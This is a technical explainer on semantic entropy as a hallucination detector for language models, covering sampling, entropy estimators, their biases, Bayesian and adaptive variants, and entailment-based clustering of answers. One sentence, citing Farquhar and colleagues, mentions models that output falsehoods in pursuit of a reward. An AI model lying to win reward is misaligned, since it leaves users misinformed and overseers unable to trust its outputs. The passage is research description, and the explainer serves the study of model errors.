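# Semantic entropy as a hallucination signal: its definition and its single-pass approximations

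## Confabulation, token probabilities and the cost of sampling

Semantic entropy measures how much a large language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it. To compute it, a program puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the entropy (a standard measure of spread, defined below) over the groups. A high value indicates that the model's answer is likely to be wrong. Because the procedure needs several answers when the user wanted only one, researchers have looked for single-pass approximations, which estimate the same uncertainty from a single answer or from the question alone. These approximations use the probabilities that the model assigns to words, or the activations inside its network.

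Semantic entropy targets one kind of hallucination, a term that has come to cover almost any false or unsupported output. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this kind confabulation, meaning an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the program's random choices. Their example is a medical question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives this answer and sometimes confabulates KRAS G12D, a different mutant. In an accompanying blog post of the same title, the Oxford group OATML suggests a simple test, which is asking again with a new seed and seeing whether the answer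 changes.

Other mechanisms can produce the same false sentence. If a model's training data had consistently paired sotorasib with G12D, the model would have learned the error and would give G12D every time. A model may also output falsehoods because its training rewarded them, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as lying in pursuit of a reward, or it may fail systematically at some type of reasoning or in an unfamiliar setting. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish all of these from confabulation and do not offer semantic entropy as a remedy for them. The method's main limitation is that it misses errors the model repeats consistently.

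The definition of confabulation applies to single answers, but a detector here can measure only a property of the question. When answers about sotorasib split between two proteins, the same process produces the correct answer and the wrong one, and semantic entropy gives both the same score.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given some text, one run of the network yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the text "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It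 appends the token to the text and runs the network again. If the token was "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole string $s$ given a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

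For "all the" this comes to 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which is equivalent. Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to have tiny probabilities whatever their content. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Many uncertainty scores therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them, which is called length normalization.

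A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. The network's raw output is a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales, so in the example above "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, and "all" drops to 0.35. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Picking that token at every step is called greedy decoding, which *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes as a common approximation to the most likely complete string. Greedy decoding can miss that string because a less probable first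 token can lead to a more probable sentence.

With the weights and the prompt fixed, the network in principle gives the same next-token distribution each time, and answers differ because tokens are drawn at random. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes token-level uncertainty, which is how peaked or flat the distributions are, from decoding uncertainty, which is added by the rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, so the sotorasib question would get the same answer on every run. Suppose that answer is G12D, by 0.51 to 0.49. The user sees the same wrong answer each time, and only the probabilities show that the alternative was almost as likely. Methods that work from one greedy answer depend on finding this sort of evidence.

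### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

with natural logarithms here. Take a model that only ever gives one of two answers to the sotorasib question. If it gives each half the time, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33, and 99 to 1 gives 0.06. If the answer never varies, the entropy is zero.

The formula does not depend on which answer is true. A model that names G12D nine times in ten has the same entropy as one that names G12C nine times in ten. Language models tend to make more errors when their answers are more spread out, but this is an empirical finding that has to be checked by experiment.

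Entropy also depends on which outcomes it is computed over. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position. For the four candidates after "So long and thanks for" it is 1.21, close to the 1.39 that four equally likely tokens would give. Sequence entropy is computed over complete strings, so it counts differences in wording. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a model that divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters. Semantic entropy is computed over meanings, so for that model it would be zero.

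### AUROC, and why wrong answers stand in for confabulations

Most studies in this field report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 1.2 and 0.3, and three correct answers scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for a warning.

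The labels in this calculation are "wrong" and "correct", although the target is confabulation, because question-answering datasets come with reference answers but no label for whether an error was arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each sentence-length answer with the reference. Labelling errors as arbitrary would require asking the model again and looking for variation, which is what the detector already does. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) explicitly define hallucination detection as predicting correctness on factual questions that the model answers without documents, "following common benchmark practice".

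Farquhar and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the wrong answers include consistent errors that it cannot be expected to catch. This seems right for semantic entropy, since an error that the model repeats every time has low entropy almost by definition. The argument doesn't apply to detectors trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, which may also detect learned misconceptions. Two detectors with the same AUROC may therefore be catching different mistakes.

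Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulation is a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained detector that could in theory spot other errors too. But they withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations, and the comparison used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Confabulation's share of errors could be quite different for a current model with a search tool.

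### Two senses of "single forward pass"

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Strictly, a single-pass method needs only one forward pass over the prompt, before any answer exists. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) use the phrase this way in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. One version of their method reads the hidden state (the vector of internal activations at a given layer and token position) at the last token of the question. Another reads it near the end of a finished answer, so the model has to write the answer first.

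Much of the literature uses the phrase more loosely, to mean generating one complete answer. Gabriel and Wang use "a single greedy forward pass" to mean one greedy answer. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) describe a method as using a single forward pass, although it collects the token entropy at every position of the output. In ordinary decoding, an answer of twenty tokens takes twenty runs of the network. Ou and colleagues include both senses in their definition of a single-pass method, which needs only "one generation or one forward pass alone".

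A score from one run over the prompt is available before the model answers, so a system can send the question to a search engine instead, but the score can reflect only the question. Scoring a complete answer happens later and can use what the model wrote. It also adds little computation, since the user wanted the answer anyway. "Single-generation method" is the clearer name for a method that scores one complete answer without sampling others.

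### What sampling costs

Sampling-based methods typically need 5 to 10 answers per question, which increases computation 5- to 10-fold according to Kossen and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1 that they graded as the model's best answer. If each answer is twenty tokens long, those eleven generations take 220 runs of the network, compared with 20 for a single-generation method and one for a method that uses only the prompt.

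Then the program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and comparing a pair means checking whether each answer implies the other. The program often compares far fewer pairs, because a new answer only has to match one member of an existing group. If all ten agree, nine pairs are enough. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added computation small, since their comparison model had 1.5 billion parameters and could compare a pair faster than the main model, with up to 30 billion, could generate one token. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, count the comparisons as part of the problem, because their number can grow with the square of the number of answers. The amount of computation also depends heavily on which model compares the answers. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length answers,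 which requires much more computation than a small dedicated model.

OATML estimates that the method takes very roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, even with only about five samples, but considers the extra reliability often worth "the extra pennies per query". Kossen and colleagues, from the same Oxford group, call the extra computation a major hurdle to adoption. Both views are reasonable. Ten times the cost of an occasional medical query is still very little money, but the same increase could keep a service that handles millions of questions a day from using the method.

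In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on brief answers from OPT, a family of open models. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to full sentences and paragraph-length biographies in *Nature* in June 2024, and added a version for models that do not expose their token probabilities. Kossen and colleagues published their hidden-state method the same month. Since then, some researchers have kept the sampling but tried to reduce the computation it requires. Ciosek and colleagues matched the detection quality of the *Nature* method with 59% of the samples. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, November 2026) replaced the pairwise checks of meaning with clustering of embeddings, which are numerical representations of the answers' content. Others have dropped the extra samples. In May 2026, Gabriel and Wang reported that scores from the token probabilities of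 one answer could match methods that need many, as did Villani and colleagues in a separate paper.

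## Sampling answers and computing the entropy of their meanings

Semantic entropy has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, so researchers report estimates based on a handful of sampled answers. They use three formulas, which can give quite different estimates for the same answers.

### Drawing the answers

Farquhar and colleagues prompt the model to answer "in a single brief but complete sentence" and draw ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. Two other settings remove improbable tokens. Top-K sampling with K = 50 keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling with P = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. After "So long and thanks for", the tokens "all", "the" and "your" have a combined probability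 of 0.92, so nucleus sampling drops "that", and the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.48. The token entropy at that position falls from 1.21 to 1.02.

The extra answer that they draw at temperature 0.1 for grading plays no part in the entropy.

Because of the cut-offs, the ten answers come from a slightly narrower distribution than the model's own. Temperature matters more. If a model gives two one-token answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.50, but at temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.22. Semantic entropy therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and it makes little sense to compare values from different settings. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature and sampling method can significantly affect how well errors are detected, while Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of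 sampling.

The program puts two sampled answers in the same meaning cluster if each implies the other when read with the question, a test called bidirectional entailment.

### The exact definition

Write $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for a complete answer string and $c$ for a meaning, which is treated as the set of all strings that express it. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of those strings:

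$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The sequence entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Merging the two Paris answers gives one meaning with probability 0.9, which lowers the semantic entropy to 0.33 nats. If the second answer were "Rome" instead, all three answers would have different meanings and both entropies would be 0.94 nats.

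The gap between the two numbers has a simple interpretation. Sequence entropy equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed:

$$H(s) = H(c) + \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, H(s \mid c)$$

In the Paris example, the wording term is 0.62, all of it from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Since this term is never negative, semantic entropy cannot exceed sequence entropy.

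Computing any of this directly would require summing over all possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, and finding the probability of each one requires running the model on it. The possible meanings are also not known in advance. Sampling gets around both problems by finding the probable strings, but it leaves out the improbable ones. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this is a problem for entropy in particular, because low-probability sentences have very large negative logarithms and can dominate the average.

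### The 2023 average

The first estimator, from Kuhn and colleagues, takes the clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that turned up in the sample and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

The formula as printed is not an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average, although Kuhn and colleagues describe it as one. It counts each cluster once, however often the model produced it. Suppose the answers to a question have two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and both appear in the sample. The true entropy is 0.33, but the formula gives the average of 0.11 and 2.30, which is 1.20, above the maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes.

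Averaging over samples instead of clusters removes that error. Nine draws in ten would then contribute 0.11 and one in ten would contribute 2.30, which averages to 0.33. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty methods, averages over samples in the option it labels as the 2023 paper's method (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*), and this is probably what Kuhn and colleagues intended. But the average is unbiased only if it uses the true probability of each meaning. In practice, the program sums the probabilities of the strings it drew, which leaves out every other phrasing of that meaning.

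### Length normalization

Because longer strings are less probable, a sum of string probabilities favours meanings that the model expressed briefly. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this with length normalization, which turns the probability of an answer of $N$ tokens into the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$\bar P(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

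If every token has probability 0.8, a four-token answer has a true probability of 0.41 and a twelve-token answer 0.07, a ratio of about six to one. After length normalization, both are 0.8. If these two answers make up the whole sample and differ in meaning, the entropy is 0.41 when weighted by the true probabilities and 0.69 when weighted by the length-normalized values.

Which of these is better depends on why the long answer is long. If the model merely chose a wordier sentence, the low probability is only weak evidence that it is unsure of the content. But a long answer may also contain more claims that could be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues interpret length normalization as an assertion that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They report that it worked in their preliminary experiments, but admit that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".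 Kuhn and colleagues had already given a case where the assertion looks doubtful. The reference answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are typically short, so a long answer may well be a sign that the model is unsure.

There is also a technical price. The length-normalized values are not probabilities of anything, and they can add up to more than one.

### Weighting and counting

The 2024 method, which is what most later papers mean by semantic entropy, deals with this by rescaling. Farquhar and colleagues add up the length-normalized values in each cluster, divide by the total over all clusters, and apply the ordinary entropy formula:

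$$\hat P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \bar P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} \bar P(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_i \hat P(C_i \mid x) \log \hat P(C_i \mid x)$$

They call this Rao–Blackwellized Monte Carlo integration. In statistics, Rao–Blackwellization means replacing a noisy quantity with its exact conditional average. The name fits loosely because the model gives exact probabilities for the sampled strings, but the total probability of each meaning is still an estimate.

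Discrete semantic entropy, the version for models that do not reveal token probabilities, uses each cluster's share of the $M$ samples instead:

$$\hat P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of samples in } C_i}{M}$$

Five samples are enough to show the difference. Three of them express meaning A and have length-normalized probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Two express meaning B, with 0.3 and 0.1. The cluster sums are 1.6 and 0.4. Dividing by their total of 2.0 gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted estimate is

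$$-0.8 \log 0.8 - 0.2 \log 0.2 = 0.50$$

The discrete estimator uses 3/5 and 2/5 and gives 0.67. This is higher because it counts all five answers equally, although the model gave the tokens in the two answers with meaning B lower probabilities. The 2023 average, applied to the raw sums, gives 0.22, which includes a negative term from the "probability" of 1.6 for meaning A.

Rescaling also discards the total probability of the sampled strings. Strings whose original probabilities add up to 0.95 cover nearly all of the model's distribution, while strings whose probabilities add up to 0.001 cover almost none of it. The rescaled cluster probabilities, and therefore the entropy, could be the same in both cases.

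Ciosek and colleagues compared the weighted estimator, with and without length normalization, to the discrete one. They tested three models (Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small) on four question sets, twelve combinations in all. With five samples per question, the length-normalized and discrete versions never differed by more than 0.012 in AUROC, probably because the geometric means of different answers tend to be similar, so weighting by them is close to counting. Leaving out length normalization lowered the average score in eleven of the twelve combinations with five samples, but raised it in ten of the twelve with only two. Many of these differences are within the error bars, and Ciosek and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to say which version is better.

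### Repeated strings and the limit of many samples

Farquhar and colleagues state that, by the law of large numbers, the discrete estimator converges to the weighted one as the number of samples grows. The law guarantees that the share of samples with a given meaning approaches the true probability of that meaning, so the discrete estimator converges to the exact semantic entropy of the distribution that the sampling settings produce. Whether the weighted estimator also converges to that value depends on how the program handles repeated strings.

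Leave length normalization aside for a moment, and suppose that every sample counts, repeats included. In $M$ draws a string with probability $P(s \mid x)$ turns up about $M \cdot P(s \mid x)$ times, and each time it adds $P(s \mid x)$ to its cluster. The program has used the probability twice, once through the sampling and once through the weight. The estimated probability of a meaning therefore approaches

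$$\frac{\sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)^2}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)^2}$$

In the Paris example, the squared probabilities are 0.25 and 0.16 for the Paris answers and 0.01 for London. Paris gets 98% of the weight instead of 90%, and the estimate settles at 0.11, a third of the true 0.33.

The weighted estimate can also be too high. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9, spread over ninety phrasings with probability 0.01 each, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1 in a single phrasing. The semantic entropy is again 0.33. The squared probabilities of the phrasings add up to 0.009 for the right answer and 0.010 for the wrong one, so the weighted estimate approaches 0.69, about the maximum for two meanings. The estimate therefore depends on how many ways each answer can be phrased, an influence that semantic entropy was designed to remove.

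If the program counts each distinct string once, the weighted estimator does converge to the true value, because the program eventually finds every string and the sums become the true probabilities. But this takes many samples. In the example with ninety phrasings, a typical set of ten samples would contain nine different versions of the right answer, with a total probability of 0.09, and one copy of the wrong answer, with a probability of 0.10. The weighted estimate is again 0.69, while simple counting gives 0.33.

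If probabilities are length-normalized and every sample is counted, including repeats, the weight of a meaning approaches its true probability multiplied by the average length-normalized probability of its answers. The weighted and discrete estimators then agree in the limit if these averages are the same for every meaning. In the five-sample example, the averages are 0.53 for A and 0.20 for B. If further sampling left the shares and averages unchanged, the weighted estimate would stay at 0.50 and the discrete one at 0.67. Counting each distinct string once does not remove this disagreement, because the length-normalized values of all possible strings do not add up to the probabilities of the meanings.

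The convergence claim holds for plain string probabilities with each distinct string counted once, but fails in general for the length-normalized method that Farquhar and colleagues use. The weighted score is therefore not simply a more precise version of the discrete one. It can still be useful as a detector, since a model's lower confidence in the wording of meaning B may indicate a real problem.

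Farquhar and colleagues do not specify in their paper how to treat repeated answers. In their blog post, they describe the step as adding up the probabilities of "answers that share a meaning", which seems to mean that every sampled answer counts. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, write the weighted estimator as a sum over responses, so repeats count each time. LM-Polygraph also counts every repeat by default, but has an option to keep only unique strings. In the five-sample example, if the two answers at 0.5 were the same string and the program counted it once, the cluster sums would be 1.1 and 0.4, and the estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.58.

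The choice has odder effects in LM-Polygraph's default setting, which averages log-probabilities without rescaling. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 in all ten samples, the cluster's "probability" is 9 and the score is −2.20. The score is not a true entropy, which cannot be negative, but it still puts such a question at the confident end, so it may be useful for ranking questions.

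Ciosek and colleagues also found two bugs in the code behind the *Nature* paper. First, the code did not store the probabilities of the special tokens that end an answer. Without the end token, the probability computed for "Paris" is that of any answer beginning with "Paris", including "Paris, France", so the probabilities of different answers can add up to more than one. Second, the code occasionally put two identical strings into different clusters, because the model that compared the answers made mistakes. Ciosek and colleagues say both bugs were rare, and they fixed them before running their own comparisons.

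### What ten samples miss

Neither the weighted nor the discrete estimate can exceed the logarithm of the number of samples. For ten samples the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30, which the discrete estimator reaches when all ten answers differ in meaning. A question with a hundred equally likely answers and one with a million would both usually score 2.30, although their true entropies are 4.61 and 13.8. Longer answers probably reach the maximum more often, since they have more ways to differ. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer one-sentence answers, because it ignores how far apart the clusters are and how much the answers vary within each one.

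The discrete estimator is also coarse. Counting only cluster sizes, ten answers can be divided into clusters in 42 ways, so there are at most 42 possible scores, and with five answers there are at most seven. Many questions will therefore have tied scores, and a detector gets only half credit for a tie.

At the other end of the scale, the program may miss a meaning altogether. The chance of this is $(1-p)^M$ for a meaning with probability $p$ and $M$ samples:

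| Probability of the meaning | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 37% |

Statisticians have known since the 1950s that entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average. Suppose a model gives the same wrong target for sotorasib one time in ten. The true entropy is 0.33, but the discrete estimate averages 0.27 with ten samples and 0.22 with five. In about a third of sets of ten samples, every answer names the right protein and the estimate is zero. A standard approximation for the average shortfall is $(K-1)/2M$, where $K$ is the number of possible meanings and $M$ is the number of samples. For ten samples this is 0.05 with two meanings and 0.45 with ten, though the approximation is poor when there are as many meanings as samples.

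AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so underestimating every question's entropy by the same amount would not affect detection. This is why the advice in Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that "5 or so is plenty" can be reasonable even though five samples measure entropy badly. But the underestimate grows with the number of meanings, which brings the scores of the most uncertain questions closer together. Sampling also adds random error, so two questions with the same true entropy can easily get scores of 0 and 0.50 from the same number of samples.

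McCabe and colleagues measured the problem on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Because the true semantic entropy is unknown, they compared ten-sample discrete estimates with a weighted estimate from 100 samples. On average the discrete estimates were too low. The mean squared error was highest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, where it ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 depending on the model, equivalent to a typical error (its square root) of 1.3 to 1.4. On HotpotQA, whose questions have one right answer and came with supporting text, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68. The 100-sample estimate may itself be some distance from the true value, which would make these error figures inaccurate, but the direction of the bias agrees with the theory.

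Their remedy comes from ecology, where a biologist who has caught a sample of animals wants to know how many species are still unseen. The clue is the number of species that turned up exactly once. If the sample contains many of these singletons, there are probably more to find. With $f_1$ singletons among $M$ samples, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is $\hat C = 1 - f_1/M$. An estimator by Chao and Shen then corrects the entropy in two ways. It multiplies each observed frequency $\hat p_i$ by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen meanings, and it divides each term of the sum by the chance that such a meaning would appear in the sample at all:

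$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^M}$$

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The discrete estimate is 1.09. The two singletons give a coverage of 0.8, and the corrected estimate is 1.42. Most of the increase comes from the singletons, which are given more weight to account for other rare meanings that the sample missed.

McCabe and colleagues also estimate the total number of meanings by dividing the number observed by the coverage $\hat C$. The four clusters in the example would give an estimate of five meanings. This step is less reliable than the entropy correction because it treats Good–Turing coverage, which estimates the total probability of the observed meanings, as the fraction of meanings observed. The two are equal only if unseen meanings are on average as probable as seen ones. Unseen meanings are usually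 rarer, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate.

The formula fails when all ten answers differ, because the coverage is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues substitute a count based on how strongly the answers imply one another; otherwise they use the larger of the two counts. This hybrid had a lower error than both the plain discrete estimator and the Chao–Shen version in all twenty combinations of model and dataset, though on BioASQ the error was still large, between 0.69 and 0.83. The hybrid was also better than the other two at flagging wrong answers.

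### Bayesian estimation and adaptive sampling

A few samples are compatible with many different distributions over meanings. The estimator from Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify therefore averages the entropy over all of these distributions, weighting each by how plausible it is given the samples.

In the basic version the number of possible meanings $K$ is known. The initial belief about their probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about how a total of one divides into $K$ parts, with a parameter $\alpha$ for every meaning. Each sample with meaning $j$ adds one to the parameter of that meaning. After $M$ samples with counts $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the expected entropy has an exact formula, in which $\psi$ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function):

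$$E[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + M) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + M}\, \psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, a single sample gives an expected entropy of 0.50. The value falls to 0.46 after two samples that agree and to 0.25 after ten that all agree. The discrete estimator gives zero in all three cases. Under the Bayesian estimate, two agreeing answers are therefore much weaker evidence that the model is sure than ten agreeing answers are.

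One of two additions that make the estimator practical uses the string probabilities as a constraint instead of a weight. The probability of a meaning must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct strings that express it, so the estimator discards every distribution that violates this. Repeated strings count only once, and the approach needs true string probabilities without length normalization. Ciosek and colleagues describe this conditioning as key to their good results. The average over the remaining distributions has no exact formula, so a program approximates it numerically. Generating 100 answers for each of 1,000 questions took more than a week on one graphics processor, while the entropy estimates took about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor.

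The other addition handles the unknown number of meanings, $K$. Ciosek and colleagues counted how many meanings appeared for each of 200 training questions and used these counts as the initial belief about $K$. The training questions need no correctness labels, but in the experiments they came from the same dataset as the test questions. If a deployed system receives quite different questions, the initial belief could be wrong, and it strongly influences the estimate when there are few samples.

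The method also yields a variance, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is. A program can draw one answer at a time and stop when the variance drops below a chosen threshold. (The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round.) Sampling stops early on easy questions, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones. In the published version of the paper, Ciosek and colleagues report that they needed 53% of the samples that the *Nature* method uses to reach the same AUROC, down from 59% in the preprint. If the *Nature* method draws ten answers, theirs needs a little over five on average. This reduces computation but not necessarily waiting time, because a program that draws its answers one after another can't generate them in parallel.

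The advantage is largest with few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, Ciosek and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.74 with two samples, compared with 0.67 for the discrete estimator. With five samples, the scores were 0.76 and 0.73. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the adaptive approach by altering the sampling to make different meanings more likely to appear, then correcting for that change. When few samples were allowed, this method matched existing ones on four question-answering datasets with about half as many samples.

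Ciosek and colleagues' Bayesian estimator works even with one sample, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84 across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The weighted and discrete estimators always return zero in that case, so their AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one sample, all of the Bayesian estimator's information comes from the probability constraint. If the sampled string has a probability of 0.95 and there are two possible meanings, the entropy cannot be higher than 0.20. If the string has a probability of 0.01, the constraint rules out almost nothing and the estimate stays close to the prior. The entailment test is unnecessary because there is no second answer to compare.

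## Deciding which answers mean the same thing

An estimate of semantic entropy depends on how the program groups the sampled answers. The estimate is too high if the program puts paraphrases into separate clusters and too low if it merges conflicting answers.

### The clustering algorithm

Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues use the same algorithm, which goes through the sampled answers once:

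1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster. A second model, the judge, predicts whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old.
3. If the judge finds entailment in both directions, the new answer joins that cluster.
4. If the new answer matches no cluster, it starts its own.
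5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has placed every answer.

Suppose the first three answers about sotorasib are "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12D" and "The target is KRAS G12C". The second answer fails the test when compared with the first, so it starts a new cluster, while the third passes and joins the first answer's cluster.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris" on its own is neither true nor false, so it entails nothing, and a judge given only the answers would have no basis for grouping it with "The capital of France is Paris". The program therefore also gives the judge the question. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" does entail the full sentence.

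### DeBERTa and GPT-3.5 as judges

Kuhn and colleagues used a version of the small language model DeBERTa trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program joins the question to each answer, puts a separator between the two texts, and uses DeBERTa to give the pair one of the three labels. It then swaps the texts and repeats the process. They tested this on 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question sets, and DeBERTa was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA, whose questions refer to a supplied passage. Accuracy fell to 61% on 100 samples drawn at temperature 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage.

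Farquhar and colleagues tested both DeBERTa and general-purpose models. They gave the general-purpose models the question and two possible answers, and asked them to judge whether the first "semantically entail[s]" the second by replying with one of the same three labels. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its predictions agreed well with human raters and led to good detection of confabulations.

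The advantage of GPT models over DeBERTa may be small. McCabe and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI was retiring the older model, and they compared the replacement with a newer DeBERTa that was not given the question. They checked both against a human annotator's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions, each with several acceptable answers. Where the annotator found more than one meaning, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human grouping on 84% of answer pairs and DeBERTa on 85%. Where the annotator found only one meaning, GPT-4o-mini agreed on 80% and DeBERTa on 89%. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on another measure of agreement in both cases, but they used DeBERTa for the rest of their work because it was cheaper.

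Even with 80% agreement, the entropy can be noticeably wrong. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing and the program wrongly separates one of them. It still judges 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 80%, but the discrete semantic entropy is 0.33 when it should be zero.

### When equivalence is not transitive

The algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. This is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) notes that texts fall into separate clusters only if the relation between them has this property. Real judges don't guarantee transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers, but they saw no noticeable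 problem in practice.

Suppose a judge accepts "in late 1998" as equivalent to both "in 1998" and "in October 1998", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. If "in late 1998" comes first, all three answers form one cluster and the entropy is zero. In any other order, they form two clusters and the discrete estimate is 0.64.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) and *VISTA* (2026), which covers models that also take images, remove the dependence on order. Their programs compare all pairs of answers, link those that match, and treat each connected group as a cluster. This always takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and makes a false match more damaging. If ten answers split evenly between G12C and G12D, one wrong link merges the two groups, and the entropy drops from 0.69 to zero. In the original algorithm, one false match misplaces only one answer, and the entropy is still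 0.67. *A statistically consistent measure* instead uses spectral clustering to remove the judge's errors. This method looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

### The BSkyB example

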